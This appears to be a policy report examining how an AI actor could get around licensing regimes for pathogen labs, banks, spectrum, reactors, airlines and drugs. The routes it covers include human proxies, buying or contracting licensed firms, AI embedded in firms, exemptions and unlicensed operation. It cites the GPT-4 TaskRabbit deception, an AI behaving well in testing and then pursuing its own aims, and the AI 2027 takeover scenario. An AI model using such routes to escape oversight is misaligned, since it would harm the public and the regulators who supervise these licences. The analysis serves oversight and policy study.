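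The responsible official at a select-agent laboratory must have authority to act for the whole organisation. The regulation requires this person to have a "physical (and not merely a telephonic or audio/visual) presence" at the laboratory (Federal Select Agent Program, *Policy Statement*, 2017). The official must make sure the laboratory follows the rules and be able to respond to accidents in time. The official is also responsible for a yearly inspection of every room where staff store or use the agents (regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile).

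Since 2017 the Federal Select Agent Program has refused to approve the same person as responsible official at two laboratories. An AI would therefore need ten officials to have ten registered laboratories, however many copies of itself it could run. But laboratories replace these officials fairly often. In 2024 the programme approved 46 changes of official among about 230 registered laboratories.

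The FBI runs a check called a security risk assessment on the official and everyone with access to the agents. Its analysts search criminal, immigration, military and mental-health databases, among other records, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). The FBI continues to monitor people after approval and receives an automatic notice if one is arrested.

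The only published figure for how long the assessment takes comes from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, whose *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that the FBI routinely finished in 45 days or less. The FBI had by then cut its backlog from 3,855 cases to 401 in about seven months. If the assessment still takes 45 days or less, it adds no time to a registration that takes about a year. An AI could catch the missing answers that often delay these forms, but in July 2024 the applicant still had to be in the United States, initial every page and sign by hand.

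### Why the requirement is an obstacle

An AI that needs people to name on a licence has to find them, and they can refuse. The rules also call for experienced people, who are likely to recognise an odd instruction. A laboratory's responsible official, for example, would probably ask why somebody ordered an unusual organism.

Some workplaces also require staff to watch one another. Nuclear plants train employees to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. Laboratories with the most dangerous select agents (119 laboratories in 2024) must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. Responsible officials must give staff the number of a confidential government hotline.

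A scheme is harder to keep secret when more people are involved. If it needs ten people, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 20 people, it rises to about 88%.

However, reports from insiders seem to be rare. The inspectors general who receive confidential complaints about select agents have had no more than five a year since 2015. That may be because laboratories are well run, or because staff take their concerns to a manager instead.

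### Why honest people may not be enough

The people named on the application may be honest and competent and still carry out an AI's plan. A director might read the AI's summary of a loan proposal, find the reasoning sound and vote for the loan. Nobody would have lied to the regulator, and colleagues would see no obvious wrongdoing to report. Licensed firms already use AI in this way (see *Buying a licensed company or working through one*).

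Shared advice also weakens the protection that comes from having many people. If all ten people in the example rely on the same AI for their information, they may all miss the same warning signs. In the worst case, the chance that anyone reports the problem falls from 65% to 10%, the same as for one person. The OCC's test of independence covers family and business ties, so it would not detect a director and a chief executive who had never met before but took all their advice from the same system.

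People can also notice something odd and accept a false explanation. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* mentions a 2023 case in which GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model with some steps. It is also much easier to get someone to do a small online job than to run a bank, and a senior banker has more to lose and more time to ask questions.

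Background checks are poorly suited to finding this kind of influence. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 security risk assessments and restricted 500 people, about one in 177. Of the 18 people restricted in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three had used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental-health record.

The FBI check covers some forms of outside control. The law bars people who act for a terrorist organisation or for a government that supports terrorism, and the programme may refuse anyone whom the authorities reasonably suspect of being a foreign agent. An AI acting for itself fits none of these descriptions. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the programme can also refuse access when necessary to protect public health and safety. Officials could use that power against someone taking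 orders from an AI, but only if they found out, and the databases they search would be unlikely to show it.

The programme also defines access as having an agent or being able to get hold of it. A person or AI that only advises the laboratory's staff does not need the check.

### What regulators have done about AI advice

In 2025 and 2026, regulators mostly discussed who is responsible when a firm's AI causes harm. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those for senior managers. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much managers need to know about the AI systems they are responsible for. Such an explanation would make it harder for a manager to blame the software, but it would not help the FCA find out in advance that an AI was making a bank's decisions.

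The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires developers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The law's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets a loan, but not giving general advice to a company's board.

Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests registering the accounts that AI agents control, limiting what they can spend and cutting them off in an emergency. Such rules could restrain an agent that holds its own account, but would not affect a director who used the company's ordinary account and followed an AI's advice. Denton asks when delegating to an AI becomes giving up one's own judgement, but does not answer.

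Regulators could ask candidates which AI systems they rely on and interview them without letting them use any AI. The interview would test what candidates understood for themselves, but it could not show whose advice they would follow once they had the job.

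## Buying a licensed company or working through one

A company that holds a licence has already recruited the people the licence must name. Somebody acting for an AI could buy that company or pay it to do the licensed work. Hiring the company seldom requires the regulator's consent, but buying it usually does, because the regulator has vetted only the current owners.

### Whether the licence passes to the buyer

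When someone buys a company's shares, the company normally keeps its licence. Industries differ in how closely officials examine the buyer. The table runs from the lightest check to the heaviest.

| Licence | What the buyer needs | Official time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved medicine | Letters to the FDA from buyer and seller | None, because the FDA does not review the buyer |
| Small charter airline | American owners and an updated registration | Update due within 30 days after the change |
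| Select-agent laboratory | An amended registration, and an FBI check on anyone who will own half or more | None published |
| Scheduled airline | American owners, and possibly a new review of the airline's fitness | None fixed |
| Nuclear reactor | The NRC's written consent beforehand | None binding |
| Spectrum | The FCC's consent beforehand | Informal target of 180 days |
| Bank | OCC clearance or Federal Reserve approval, plus OCC approval of a new business plan | 60 to 180 days for the OCC's clearance |

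The check on transferring an approved medicine to a new owner is light because the approval covers the product, and the evidence about a product doesn't change with its owner. The buyer takes over the seller's promises to the FDA, and the two companies choose the date of the transfer. The buyer needs the FDA's consent for some later changes, such as a major change in how or where it makes the drug. The agency aims to decide those requests in four months. An AI with enough money could therefore buy an approved drug instead of running ten years of trials.

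A laboratory that holds select agents must apply to amend its registration before its ownership changes. The FBI check also covers people who manage the work with the agents. Few of these laboratories could be bought, because companies hold only about 40 of the registrations and most of the others belong to universities and public bodies.

### Airlines and reactors

American citizens must own at least 75% of an American airline's voting shares and actually control the company. Its president and two-thirds of its directors and senior managers must also be citizens. A scheduled airline must tell the Department of Transportation when somebody new acquires 10% of its voting shares, and officials may then review whether the airline is still fit to fly.

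The purchase of a small charter company gets less attention. The certificate stays with the company, and the new owner mostly has to update a registration and keep qualified managers. Since a new applicant may wait 12 to 18 months for an inspector, an American buyer can save considerable time by buying an existing charter company. The certificate still covers only the aircraft and types of flight it lists.

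Merging two airlines takes longer than buying one. Alaska Airlines agreed to buy Hawaiian Airlines in December 2023 and completed the purchase in September 2024. The FAA did not let the two operate under a single certificate until October 2025.

Nobody may transfer a reactor licence, or control of the company that holds it, without the NRC's written consent. The agency examines the buyer's finances and technical staff and lets the public request a hearing. The law also forbids foreign control of a commercial reactor. Congress relaxed that ban in 2024 for owners from India and from members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

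In March 2023 the power company Vistra agreed to buy Energy Harbor, which owned four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The companies applied to the NRC in April, and the agency consented about five and a half months later, at the end of September. They closed the deal in March 2024, after the federal energy regulator had also approved it. An experienced power company thus gained four working reactors within a year, while TerraPower waited 23 months for permission to start building one. But existing plants are expensive, and their output is often already promised to customers.

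### Spectrum

By law, the FCC judges the buyer of a radio licence as if the buyer were applying for the licence. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on SpaceX's purchase of spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite and mobile company, officials consider the buyer's citizenship, character, finances and technical ability, then weigh the sale's harms to the public against its benefits.

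SpaceX and EchoStar asked the FCC on 18 September 2025 to approve their $17 billion deal. The FCC approved it on 12 May 2026, 236 days after the application and 224 days after the agency's first notice. The companies had added more licences in November, so the FCC published a second notice on 25 November. The agency met its informal 180-day target only if the count starts from that second notice, 168 days before the approval.

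On the same day, the FCC approved EchoStar's sale of other frequencies to AT&T. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on that sale shows the same filing date and only one notice, on 30 September, so this decision missed the target by 44 days. A lapse in federal funding shut down much of the government for 43 days at the start of the review, which may explain most of the delay.

SpaceX needed more than this approval to have a working network. A trust will hold the licences until the final transfer, partly so that SpaceX can get approvals abroad. The companies expect that transfer around 30 November 2027. SpaceX must also meet construction deadlines. When the FCC approved the purchase, it was still considering SpaceX's separate application to fly up to 15,000 satellites that would use these frequencies.

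Even so, SpaceX got about 65 megahertz of spectrum without waiting for an auction, which removed the term W from its total. It needed a willing seller, and EchoStar, which had delayed several interest payments in 2025, wanted money to pay off debt.

Some permissions can be transferred with much less scrutiny. EchoStar also had the right to serve American customers from two satellites licensed abroad, and it only had to notify the FCC of that right's transfer within 30 days afterwards.

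The U.S. House of Representatives' *Keep It Moving Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would make the 180-day target binding. The FCC would have 15 days to check that an application was complete, seven more to publish a notice, and then 180 to decide. It would have a year to decide if it sent formal questions or referred the deal to Team Telecom, the committee that reviews foreign owners. An applicant still waiting after the deadline could get a court order within 72 hours. The FCC would then have to approve the deal or prove to a judge, with clear and convincing evidence, that the deal was against the public interest. The bill would therefore help applicants whose plans raise questions that officials cannot settle quickly.

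### Banks

Anyone who wants to control a national bank must first notify the OCC. The OCC's *Change in control of a national bank or Federal savings association* (2023) defines control as the right to vote 25% of any class of voting shares, or the power to direct the bank's management or policies. The buyer may go ahead if the OCC does not object within 60 days of declaring the notice complete. The OCC can extend this period by 30 days and then twice by 45 days, to a maximum of 180 days.

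The OCC often presumes control at 10%, for example when no other shareholder would have a larger stake. It also adds together the shares of people who act in concert, even without an express agreement. The OCC's *Change in Bank Control* (2023) lists its reasons for objecting, including doubts about the buyer's finances, competence, experience or integrity, and failure to provide all the required information.

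A company that buys a full-service bank usually needs the Federal Reserve's approval, because it becomes a bank holding company. The legal definition, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1841*, covers a company that has 25% of the votes or controls the election of most of the directors. The application counts as approved if the Fed doesn't act within 91 days of receiving a complete record, but the Fed can keep asking questions before it treats the record as complete.

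A company that buys a full-service bank becomes a bank holding company, which may generally engage only in banking and related business. A company that ran data centres or robot factories would therefore struggle to buy such a bank, but a rich individual who owned that company would not face the same limit. The limit also doesn't apply to buyers of most trust banks, who need only the OCC's clearance.

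### How long bank purchases have taken

A Troutman Pepper Locke lawyer says in the firm's *Point-of-Sale Finance Series* (2026) that buying a bank can take less than six months, half as long as starting one. Four recent attempts by outsiders took longer or failed.

| Buyer and bank | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBiz, Centrust | Applied October 2023 | Approved February 2025 | 16 months |
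| OakNorth, Community Unity | Agreed to buy March 2025 | OCC approved November 2026 | 20 months |
| Enova, Grasshopper | Agreed to buy December 2025 | Withdrew September 2026 | 9 months |
| OppFi, BNC | Applied June 2026 | Withdrew November 2026 | 4 months |

SmartBiz, which arranges loans for small businesses, applied to the OCC in October 2023 to buy a bank, and filed with the Federal Reserve four months later. It completed the purchase in March 2025, according to Banking Dive. Erebor got a new charter in about half that time. The comparison favours Erebor, because SmartBiz spent most of its wait under officials who approved few such deals. A consultant who worked on the purchase said the OCC's approval was its first for a financial technology firm since 2021.

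OakNorth, a British online bank with $9.8 billion in assets, sought to buy a Michigan bank with $64.3 million, according to American Banker's *UK's OakNorth to acquire Detroit-area community bank*. A year after the deal was announced, OakNorth's chief executive said approval was "hopefully months away", according to Bloomberg's *UK Lender OakNorth Hiring in the US as Bank Acquisition Nears* (2026). The Federal Reserve had refused to approve the deal until OakNorth moved its parent company from Jersey to the United Kingdom, according to City AM's *Federal Reserve orders Oaknorth to set up UK holding firm*. The OCC approved the purchase on 19 November 2026, though EconoTimes could not confirm in *OakNorth Wins U.S. Approval To Acquire Michigan Bank, Secure National Charter* (2026) that it had closed.

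OppFi, an online lender in Chicago, agreed in April 2026 to pay $130 million for the parent of BNC National Bank, which has $1.1 billion in assets. OppFi had been ready to apply for a new charter but preferred to buy a bank because that would save the time needed to build systems and attract deposits. S&P Global (2026) reported that both companies expected approval by the end of the year.

OppFi applied to three federal agencies on 27 June. Within three weeks, 20 state attorneys general had objected to its plan to buy a bank and to a similar plan by Enova, another high-cost lender (Berry, 2026, *State AGs sound alarm over Enova, OppFi buying banks*). They argued that both companies wanted to escape state limits on interest rates. A national bank can lend across the country at rates that many states forbid. A consumer group that opposed the OppFi deal said the charter would have let the company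 charge 195% interest in every state (Rouzer, 2026, *OppFi Becomes Second Predatory Lender to Abandon National Bank Bid*).

Enova withdrew first, complaining that the approval process for companies that aren't banks had no clear standards, according to Kline (2026), in *Why nonbank lender Enova pulled the plug on buying a bank*. OppFi withdrew its applications on 3 November, 129 days after filing, with much the same complaint. Its merger agreement with BNCCORP remained in effect, according to secwatch.observer's *OppFi withdraws OCC, Fed, FDIC applications for BNCCORP deal* (2026), so OppFi could apply again, although the press treated the purchase as abandoned, as in PYMNTS's *OppFi Abandons BNC Bank Purchase* (2026).

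These buyers were unusual, and an established American bank buying a neighbour would probably wait less. But an AI's representatives would also be newcomers with unfamiliar plans. The people who objected to OppFi and Enova had studied the companies' existing businesses, so better paperwork would not have answered their objections.

### The search for a company to buy

The six-month figure also excludes the time spent looking for a bank to buy. The same lawyer warns that buyers may search for six to 12 months without finding one, when they could have opened a new bank in about 12 months. SmartBiz looked at "hundreds" of lenders before it found one with the right business, good managers and no trouble with regulators.

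The length of the search can determine whether trying to buy a licensed company saves time. Suppose the search has an even chance of success, reviewing a purchase takes six months, and getting a new charter takes 12. A buyer that searches for nine months opens after 15 months if it succeeds, or after 21 if it fails and then applies for a charter. The average is 18 months, six more than if it had applied for a charter at once. With a one-month search, the average falls to ten. In this example, trying to buy first saves time on average only if the search takes less than three months.

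An AI could do part of the search for a bank to buy very quickly, because there are only about 4,000 American banks and they publish their accounts every quarter. It could also prepare a charter application in the meantime. But the bank's owners have to be willing to sell. BNC was profitable and wasn't looking for a buyer when its managers first met OppFi's in autumn 2025, and the two companies took about half a year to reach an agreement.

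Price would be less of an obstacle for a well-funded AI. SoFi, an online lender, agreed in 2021 to pay $22.3 million for a small Californian bank.

### Why a purchase often moves the review

An applicant for a new bank charter has to defend its business plan before it opens, while the buyer of an existing bank has to do so when it wants to change what the bank does. The Troutman lawyer says regulators examine the plan, managers, finances and controls just as fully in either case.

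SmartBiz needed the OCC's approval for the bank's new business model as well as the Federal Reserve's approval to own it. Orrick's *OCC conditionally grants bank's application for fintech purchase* (2025) lists the conditions:

- The bank must give 60 days' notice of any material change to its plan and wait for the OCC's agreement.
- For two years it needs the OCC's consent to each new director or executive.
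- It must keep its loans within the mix described in the plan.
- Its parent had to add $6 million of capital.

The OCC also set a minimum leverage ratio of 11%. This requirement and the condition on changes to the plan both apply for the first three years. Erebor accepted very similar terms for its new charter, so buying a bank gave SmartBiz no more freedom than Erebor got.

A clear advantage of buying is that an operating bank normally has deposit insurance and an account at the Federal Reserve, and keeps both under the new owner. An applicant for a new uninsured trust bank currently can't get such an account because of the Fed's pause. A buyer that left the bank's ordinary business alone would also have less to explain. The bank could still be useful to an AI that mainly wanted payments nobody else could block, though examiners would keep visiting and reading its books.

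Regulators also look for control that changes hands without a sale, which the FCC calls a de facto transfer. According to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor*, this happens when a broadcaster no longer has the final say over its programmes, staff and finances. In 2026 the FCC was investigating whether the owner of more than 80 television stations had given up control in this way. It ordered the company to apply within 30 days for early renewal of all its licences, which put them at risk. The company replied that it had already disclosed the ownership questions and that the order was unprecedented.

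Banking law likewise covers anyone with the power to direct a bank "directly or indirectly". An investor with between 10% and 25% of the votes can usually avoid a full notice by promising to take no more than one board seat, to have only customary contact with managers and to do only normal business with the bank. These promises cover the usual ways one person influences another's company, but not a bank whose managers own all the shares and follow an AI's advice. The OCC's rules define control as held by a "person", meaning a human being, a company or a group of them, so an AI could have influence that the definition doesn't cover. The OCC could still act against the people involved if they had concealed an agreement among themselves.

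### Sponsor banks

A sponsor bank is a chartered bank that lets another firm offer banking services under the bank's charter. Customers use the firm's app, while the bank holds the deposits or makes the loans. OppFi works this way with three banks, which make the loans that OppFi services. OppFi failed to get its own charter when it withdrew its applications to buy BNC, but it still had a large business that depended on other banks' charters, and that day it repeated its forecast of at least $600 million in revenue for 2026.

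Troutman's lawyers call a bank partnership the quickest way to reach the market. Setting one up still takes time, because the bank's contract requires the firm to follow much of the regulation that applies to the bank, and the firm has to build systems to comply. An AI could write the policies and much of the software, but it would then have to wait for the bank to check the firm's owners, test the systems and agree to the contract.

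The bank remains responsible for what happens under its charter. In 2023 the federal banking agencies told banks to investigate a partner before signing, monitor it afterwards and plan how to end the arrangement. Officials punished several sponsor banks between 2022 and 2024. The lawyers say enforcement has since become lighter and shifted towards controls on money laundering.

The bankruptcy of Synapse in April 2024 shows how badly supervision can go wrong. Synapse was a technology company that connected finance apps with sponsor banks and kept records of which customer owned what. Its records didn't match the banks' records. More than 100,000 people lost access to their savings, and the court's trustee estimated that between $65 million and $96 million was missing. These banks had lost track of whose money they held, so they would have had difficulty noticing that a customer was acting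 for an AI.

### Leased spectrum and resold mobile service

A company can sell mobile service without owning any spectrum by buying capacity from a licensed network. AT&T serves 11 million subscribers through such resellers. EchoStar's Boost Mobile brand, which has about 7.5 million subscribers, now relies on AT&T's transmitters while running some of the network's central equipment itself. A reseller must register with the FCC as a telephone company, but it doesn't need a radio licence.

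A firm that wants to transmit can lease frequencies from a licence holder. If the holder keeps control and supervises the firm, the holder generally has to notify the FCC only 21 days before the firm starts, or ten days for a lease of up to a year. AT&T used such a lease while it waited to buy EchoStar's spectrum. It announced on 17 November 2025 that it was already using some of the frequencies, 60 days after applying to buy them and almost six months before the FCC approved the sale.

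Satellite companies can connect to ordinary phones in the same way, on frequencies leased from a mobile operator. The operator must make sure the satellite company follows the FCC's rules and can lose its licence if it fails to do so. The operator can also end the lease, and an AI that wanted secure communications would have to accept that risk.

### Contract research, manufacturing and flights

Drug companies routinely hire contract research firms to run trials. A company can transfer some or all of its legal duties to the research firm in writing, and the firm then answers to the FDA for them. The company keeps any duties the contract leaves out. Contract manufacturers register their factories with the FDA and accept inspections, while the drug's owner must check that the product meets its specifications. An AI that hires these firms doesn't have to build clinics or factories, but the trials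 take just as long.

A customer can also pay a registered laboratory to study a select agent, and the laboratory's responsible official answers for the work. The laboratory can send the customer its results, but it can send the pathogen only if the customer is registered too. This makes a laboratory's registration harder for an outsider to use than a bank's or an airline's licence.

Aircraft are easier to use by contract. Anyone can charter a flight from a licensed company, often on the same day. An airline can also lease an aircraft with its crew, an arrangement called a wet lease. The company that supplies the crew usually keeps operational control, which means it decides whether a flight starts, continues or stops. The FAA uses the terms of a lease between airlines to determine which one has that control. A pilot can refuse a dangerous flight whatever the customer wants, but has little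 reason to ask who ultimately wanted the cargo moved.

### An AI already inside a licensed firm

A licensed firm may already have installed the AI, in which case the AI may not need to buy a company or contract with one. The firm holds the licence, employs the people named on it and has passed its inspections. The firm can usually give an AI new work without asking the regulator.

Licensed companies already commonly delegate work to AI. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in November 2024, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI. Only 2% of the uses were fully autonomous, but 46% of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The number of firms using AI and the amount of work they delegate to it have probably grown since. Also in November 2024, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California announced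 that it was installing a generative AI tool to help staff search technical documents. The tool does not operate the reactor, but staff use what they find to plan work at the plant.

Some licence holders also develop AI. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired X.AI, which makes the Grok models, so one group now trains advanced AI and holds satellite, radio and launch licences. Three months later the FCC decided that SpaceX was fit to hold EchoStar's spectrum. It had to answer one objection, that China might influence Elon Musk, and found no evidence for it.

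Under outsourcing rules, a firm remains responsible for work it delegates. An American bank that hires another company for certain services, such as data processing, must tell its regulator within 30 days, and officials can then inspect the supplier as if the bank did the work itself. Since January 2025, financial firms in the European Union have had to keep a register of their technology suppliers and have a plan for leaving any that support important functions. These rules make it easier to find out which AI a bank uses and to replace it, but they mostly don't require permission beforehand.

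Rules on model risk deal with the chance that a bank will lose money by trusting a faulty calculation. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set the pattern in 2011, when they told banks to list their models, have people who had not built a model test it, compare its predictions with what happened, and limit its use where it was unreliable. Their guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into numerical estimates. This definition fits a program that scores loan applications better than an AI assistant that drafts contracts, answers staff questions and operates other software.

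The larger weakness is that these tests are designed to find mistakes, so an AI that behaved well during testing and pursued its own aims only later could pass them all. Ordinary security controls would then matter more. A bank can require two people to approve a large payment, give the AI access only to the systems it needs, and keep a log that the AI can't alter. These controls work against an AI for the same reasons they work against a dishonest employee, provided that the people who approve payments don't simply accept what the AI tells them.

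Unlike a dishonest employee, who usually works for one firm, an AI may have copies working at a bank, a mobile operator and a drug company at the same time, because a few developers supply most of the strongest models. Each regulator supervises its own licence holders, and none is responsible for assessing what those copies could do together.

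## Exemptions, emergency powers and operating without a licence

An actor that buys or hires a licensed company still works under a licence. An actor can also operate without the ordinary approval if a government lifts the requirement or the actor ignores it.

### Emergency authorisation of the Covid-19 vaccines

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a medical product that it has not approved. It must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that the product works.

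The first Covid-19 vaccine authorised in the United States, from Pfizer and BioNTech, arrived 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists in China publish the sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna settles on the design of its vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
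| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer start their large trials | 198 |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies for emergency authorisation | 314 |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 335 |

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in only two days, so a faster designer would have saved almost no time. Vaccine companies saved years mainly by working in parallel. They prepared the large trials while still following the first volunteers, and they manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government paid for some of this work and promised to buy doses, which reduced the companies' risk.

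Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 44,000 people. The disease was spreading so fast that 170 of them caught it within four months, enough for a clear result. The FDA also wanted two months of safety data on at least half the participants, which no AI could have produced sooner.

The FDA then took 21 days to decide. Like the priority voucher for drugs, the emergency route shortened the review but still required the trial. A government that accepts the risk can approve a vaccine before starting a large trial. Russia did this with Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, four months before the FDA's decision, after testing it on 76 people.

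### Temporary permission to use spectrum

In extraordinary circumstances, the FCC can let a company use frequencies for up to 180 days at a time without the usual licence. In March 2020, as Americans began working from home, it gave T-Mobile 60 days' use of extra frequencies that other licence holders had agreed to lend. T-Mobile already had the masts and customers to use them, so it gained much more than a company with no network would have.

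The FCC can withdraw temporary authority just as quickly. Serafini (2018) told the satellite company Swarm in a short email, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, that the agency had suspended a temporary grant so that it could first examine an apparent unauthorised launch.

### Reactors that avoid the ordinary licence

In May 2025 the US president told the Department of Energy to authorise at least three advanced test reactors, with the goal of starting them by 4 July 2026. The department has its own legal power to authorise research and demonstration reactors, so the companies in this pilot programme don't need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The department still reviews safety, but it also had a political deadline to meet.

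At least four of the reactors had started by late 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 started first, at Idaho National Laboratory in June, followed later that month by Valar Atomics' Ward 250. Deployable Energy's Unity started next, meeting the target of three reactors, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed in early July (Department of Energy, 2026).

The third reactor started a little over 13 months after the president's order, while TerraPower waited 23 months for permission to build at Kemmerer. However, TerraPower's plant is far larger, and a reactor in the pilot counts as started once it reaches criticality, the point at which the nuclear reaction sustains itself. The Antares, Valar and Aalo reactors reached criticality at zero power, producing no electricity and almost no heat. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026), in *Trump DOE hits its target on small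 nuclear reactors*, describe the next steps as the hard part.

A company that wants to sell electricity normally still needs the NRC's licence. The licence may become easier to get, because the NRC has proposed new rules for reviewing designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, according to POWER Magazine.

The armed forces can authorise reactors for their own use. A second order from May 2025 required the army to have one running at an American base by the end of September 2028. It also required the Department of Energy to use its powers to approve privately funded reactors at its own sites for AI data centres. Some of the country's largest computing sites could therefore get their own nuclear power without an NRC review, although the government would own the land.

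### Special zones and permissive countries

A company can also look for a place with lighter rules. In 2013 Honduras passed a law allowing zones with their own courts, taxes and regulations. Próspera, a privately run zone on the island of Roatán, let companies in regulated industries adopt a foreign country's rules or propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, went there to test a gene therapy on people and did not need the FDA's permission.

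The legal basis for the zone lasted less than ten years. The Honduran congress voted to repeal the law in April 2022, and the country's supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera kept operating and demanded almost $11 billion, nearly a third of the country's annual output, from Honduras through international arbitration. A government may therefore find it expensive to take back an exemption once investors have relied on it.

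A permissive country is useful only for activities that can move there. A company that tests a medicine in Honduras still needs the FDA's approval to sell it to Americans, and a Honduran reactor can't power a data centre in Texas. Computing is easier to move, because customers can use it over the internet, but the host country needs enough electricity and chips.

### The zones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast with two endings, describes how governments might grant such zones to AIs. In the ending where AI companies don't slow down, a superintelligent AI advises most senior American officials by early 2028. It persuades the military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs tell officials in Beijing the same about the United States.

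Both governments then set up special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where AIs plan the work and "red tape is waived". By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. More zones open around the world in 2029, and the AIs have little trouble getting permission to expand when they run out of room. The AIs take over in 2030. Outside the zones, new medicines still have to go through the FDA, which moves at a speed the scenario calls unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow".

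In this story, one political decision replaces many approvals. A large factory complex might otherwise need building permits, air permits, a power supply and permission to fly drones, each from different officials who could refuse. A waiver removes all the reviews, rounds of questions and conditions for opening. The AI then has to persuade a few leaders instead of satisfying dozens of agencies. It would still have to build the factories, but with government support.

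A 2005 law already gives the US Secretary of Homeland Security a power of this kind, to waive any legal requirement that would slow the construction of border barriers. In April 2008 the secretary, Michael Chertoff, used it to set aside more than 30 laws along about 470 miles of the Mexican border. Opponents can challenge a waiver only on constitutional grounds, and only within 60 days.

The forecast is much more speculative than that precedent. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, and the AI in their story gets its zones only after winning the trust of the people who could stop it. Even so, the story doesn't require officials to want an AI takeover. They grant the zones because they fear a rival country, which is also why governments build protected AI sites in the 2022 critique of Karnofsky.

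### Limits on emergency powers

Courts can overrule a government that claims too much power. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back.

Emergency permissions can also end early. In March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients, then withdrew the authorisation in June after new evidence no longer supported its use. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but this limit is weak in practice because presidents have kept renewing the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

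The narrow scope of these powers probably matters more. An emergency authorisation covers one product, and the border law covers only barriers and roads near the border. No existing American law lets the president suspend every licence requirement inside a zone, so Congress would have to pass one, and states would have to cooperate on matters they control.

These limits depend on somebody going to court or persuading legislators, and on judges who work at human speed. A ruling after 55 days would be soon enough to stop a new factory from opening, but it might be too late if the waiver let an AI use computers, robots or money that already existed.

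### Swarm's satellites

An actor that ignores a licence requirement avoids the wait, but officials may notice and respond. Public cases show how long that can take.

Swarm planned a communications network of satellites, each about the size of a paperback book. According to ARRL (2019), the American association for amateur radio, Swarm applied to the FCC in April 2017 to launch and operate four of them. The FCC refused in December because it feared the satellites were too small for others to track reliably. An Indian rocket carried them into orbit anyway on 12 January 2018.

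The FCC suspended Swarm's temporary grant on 7 March, 54 days after the launch, so it knew about the launch by then. The launch was public, and anyone who compared the list of satellites on board with the FCC's records could see that Swarm's had no licence.

Swarm settled with the FCC in December 2018. It admitted the unlawful acts, accepted a five-year compliance plan and paid $900,000, according to Quartz's *The first illegal satellite launch came with a $900,000 penalty*. Two weeks earlier, it had launched three more satellites, this time with the FCC's permission (Fortune, 2018). SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021.

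Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the penalty was probably too small to deter others, but expected the bad publicity to deter them (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*). Swarm had a strong reason to settle because it needed the FCC's goodwill for every later satellite. An actor that needed only one launch would not have had that reason.

### Binance

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance opened in 2017 and served American customers without registering as a money transmitter. Federal prosecutors had reportedly begun investigating by 2018, but the company did not plead guilty until November 2023.

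Binance admitted running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, lacking proper controls against money laundering and breaking sanctions law. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, leave the American market and accept outside monitors. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and served four months in prison after pleading guilty to a related charge. The president pardoned him in October 2025.

Officials noticed Binance early but took about five years to punish it. By then it had become the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange and was rich enough to pay the penalty and keep operating elsewhere. It needed no building in the United States or account at the Federal Reserve, because customers reached it over the internet and could pay in digital assets that no bank controlled.

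### xAI's gas turbines

Gas turbines are the quickest large alternative to a reactor. They can arrive on trailers, but they pollute the air, so large ones normally need an air permit. Solar panels with batteries need no air permit, but they take up much more land and usually need local planning consent.

The AI company xAI began running turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in mid-2024 without an air permit. Local health officials treated them as temporary equipment that could stay for up to a year. In spring 2025 an environmental law group photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines. The county gave xAI a permit for 15 that July. Under a federal rule issued in January 2026, turbines of this size are not exempt from air permits just because they are portable.

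xAI had meanwhile installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for its next data centre, Colossus 2. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, based the figure in that title on emails from regulators. The company, by then part of SpaceX, said in July that removing all the unpermitted turbines would take a year, according to Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*.

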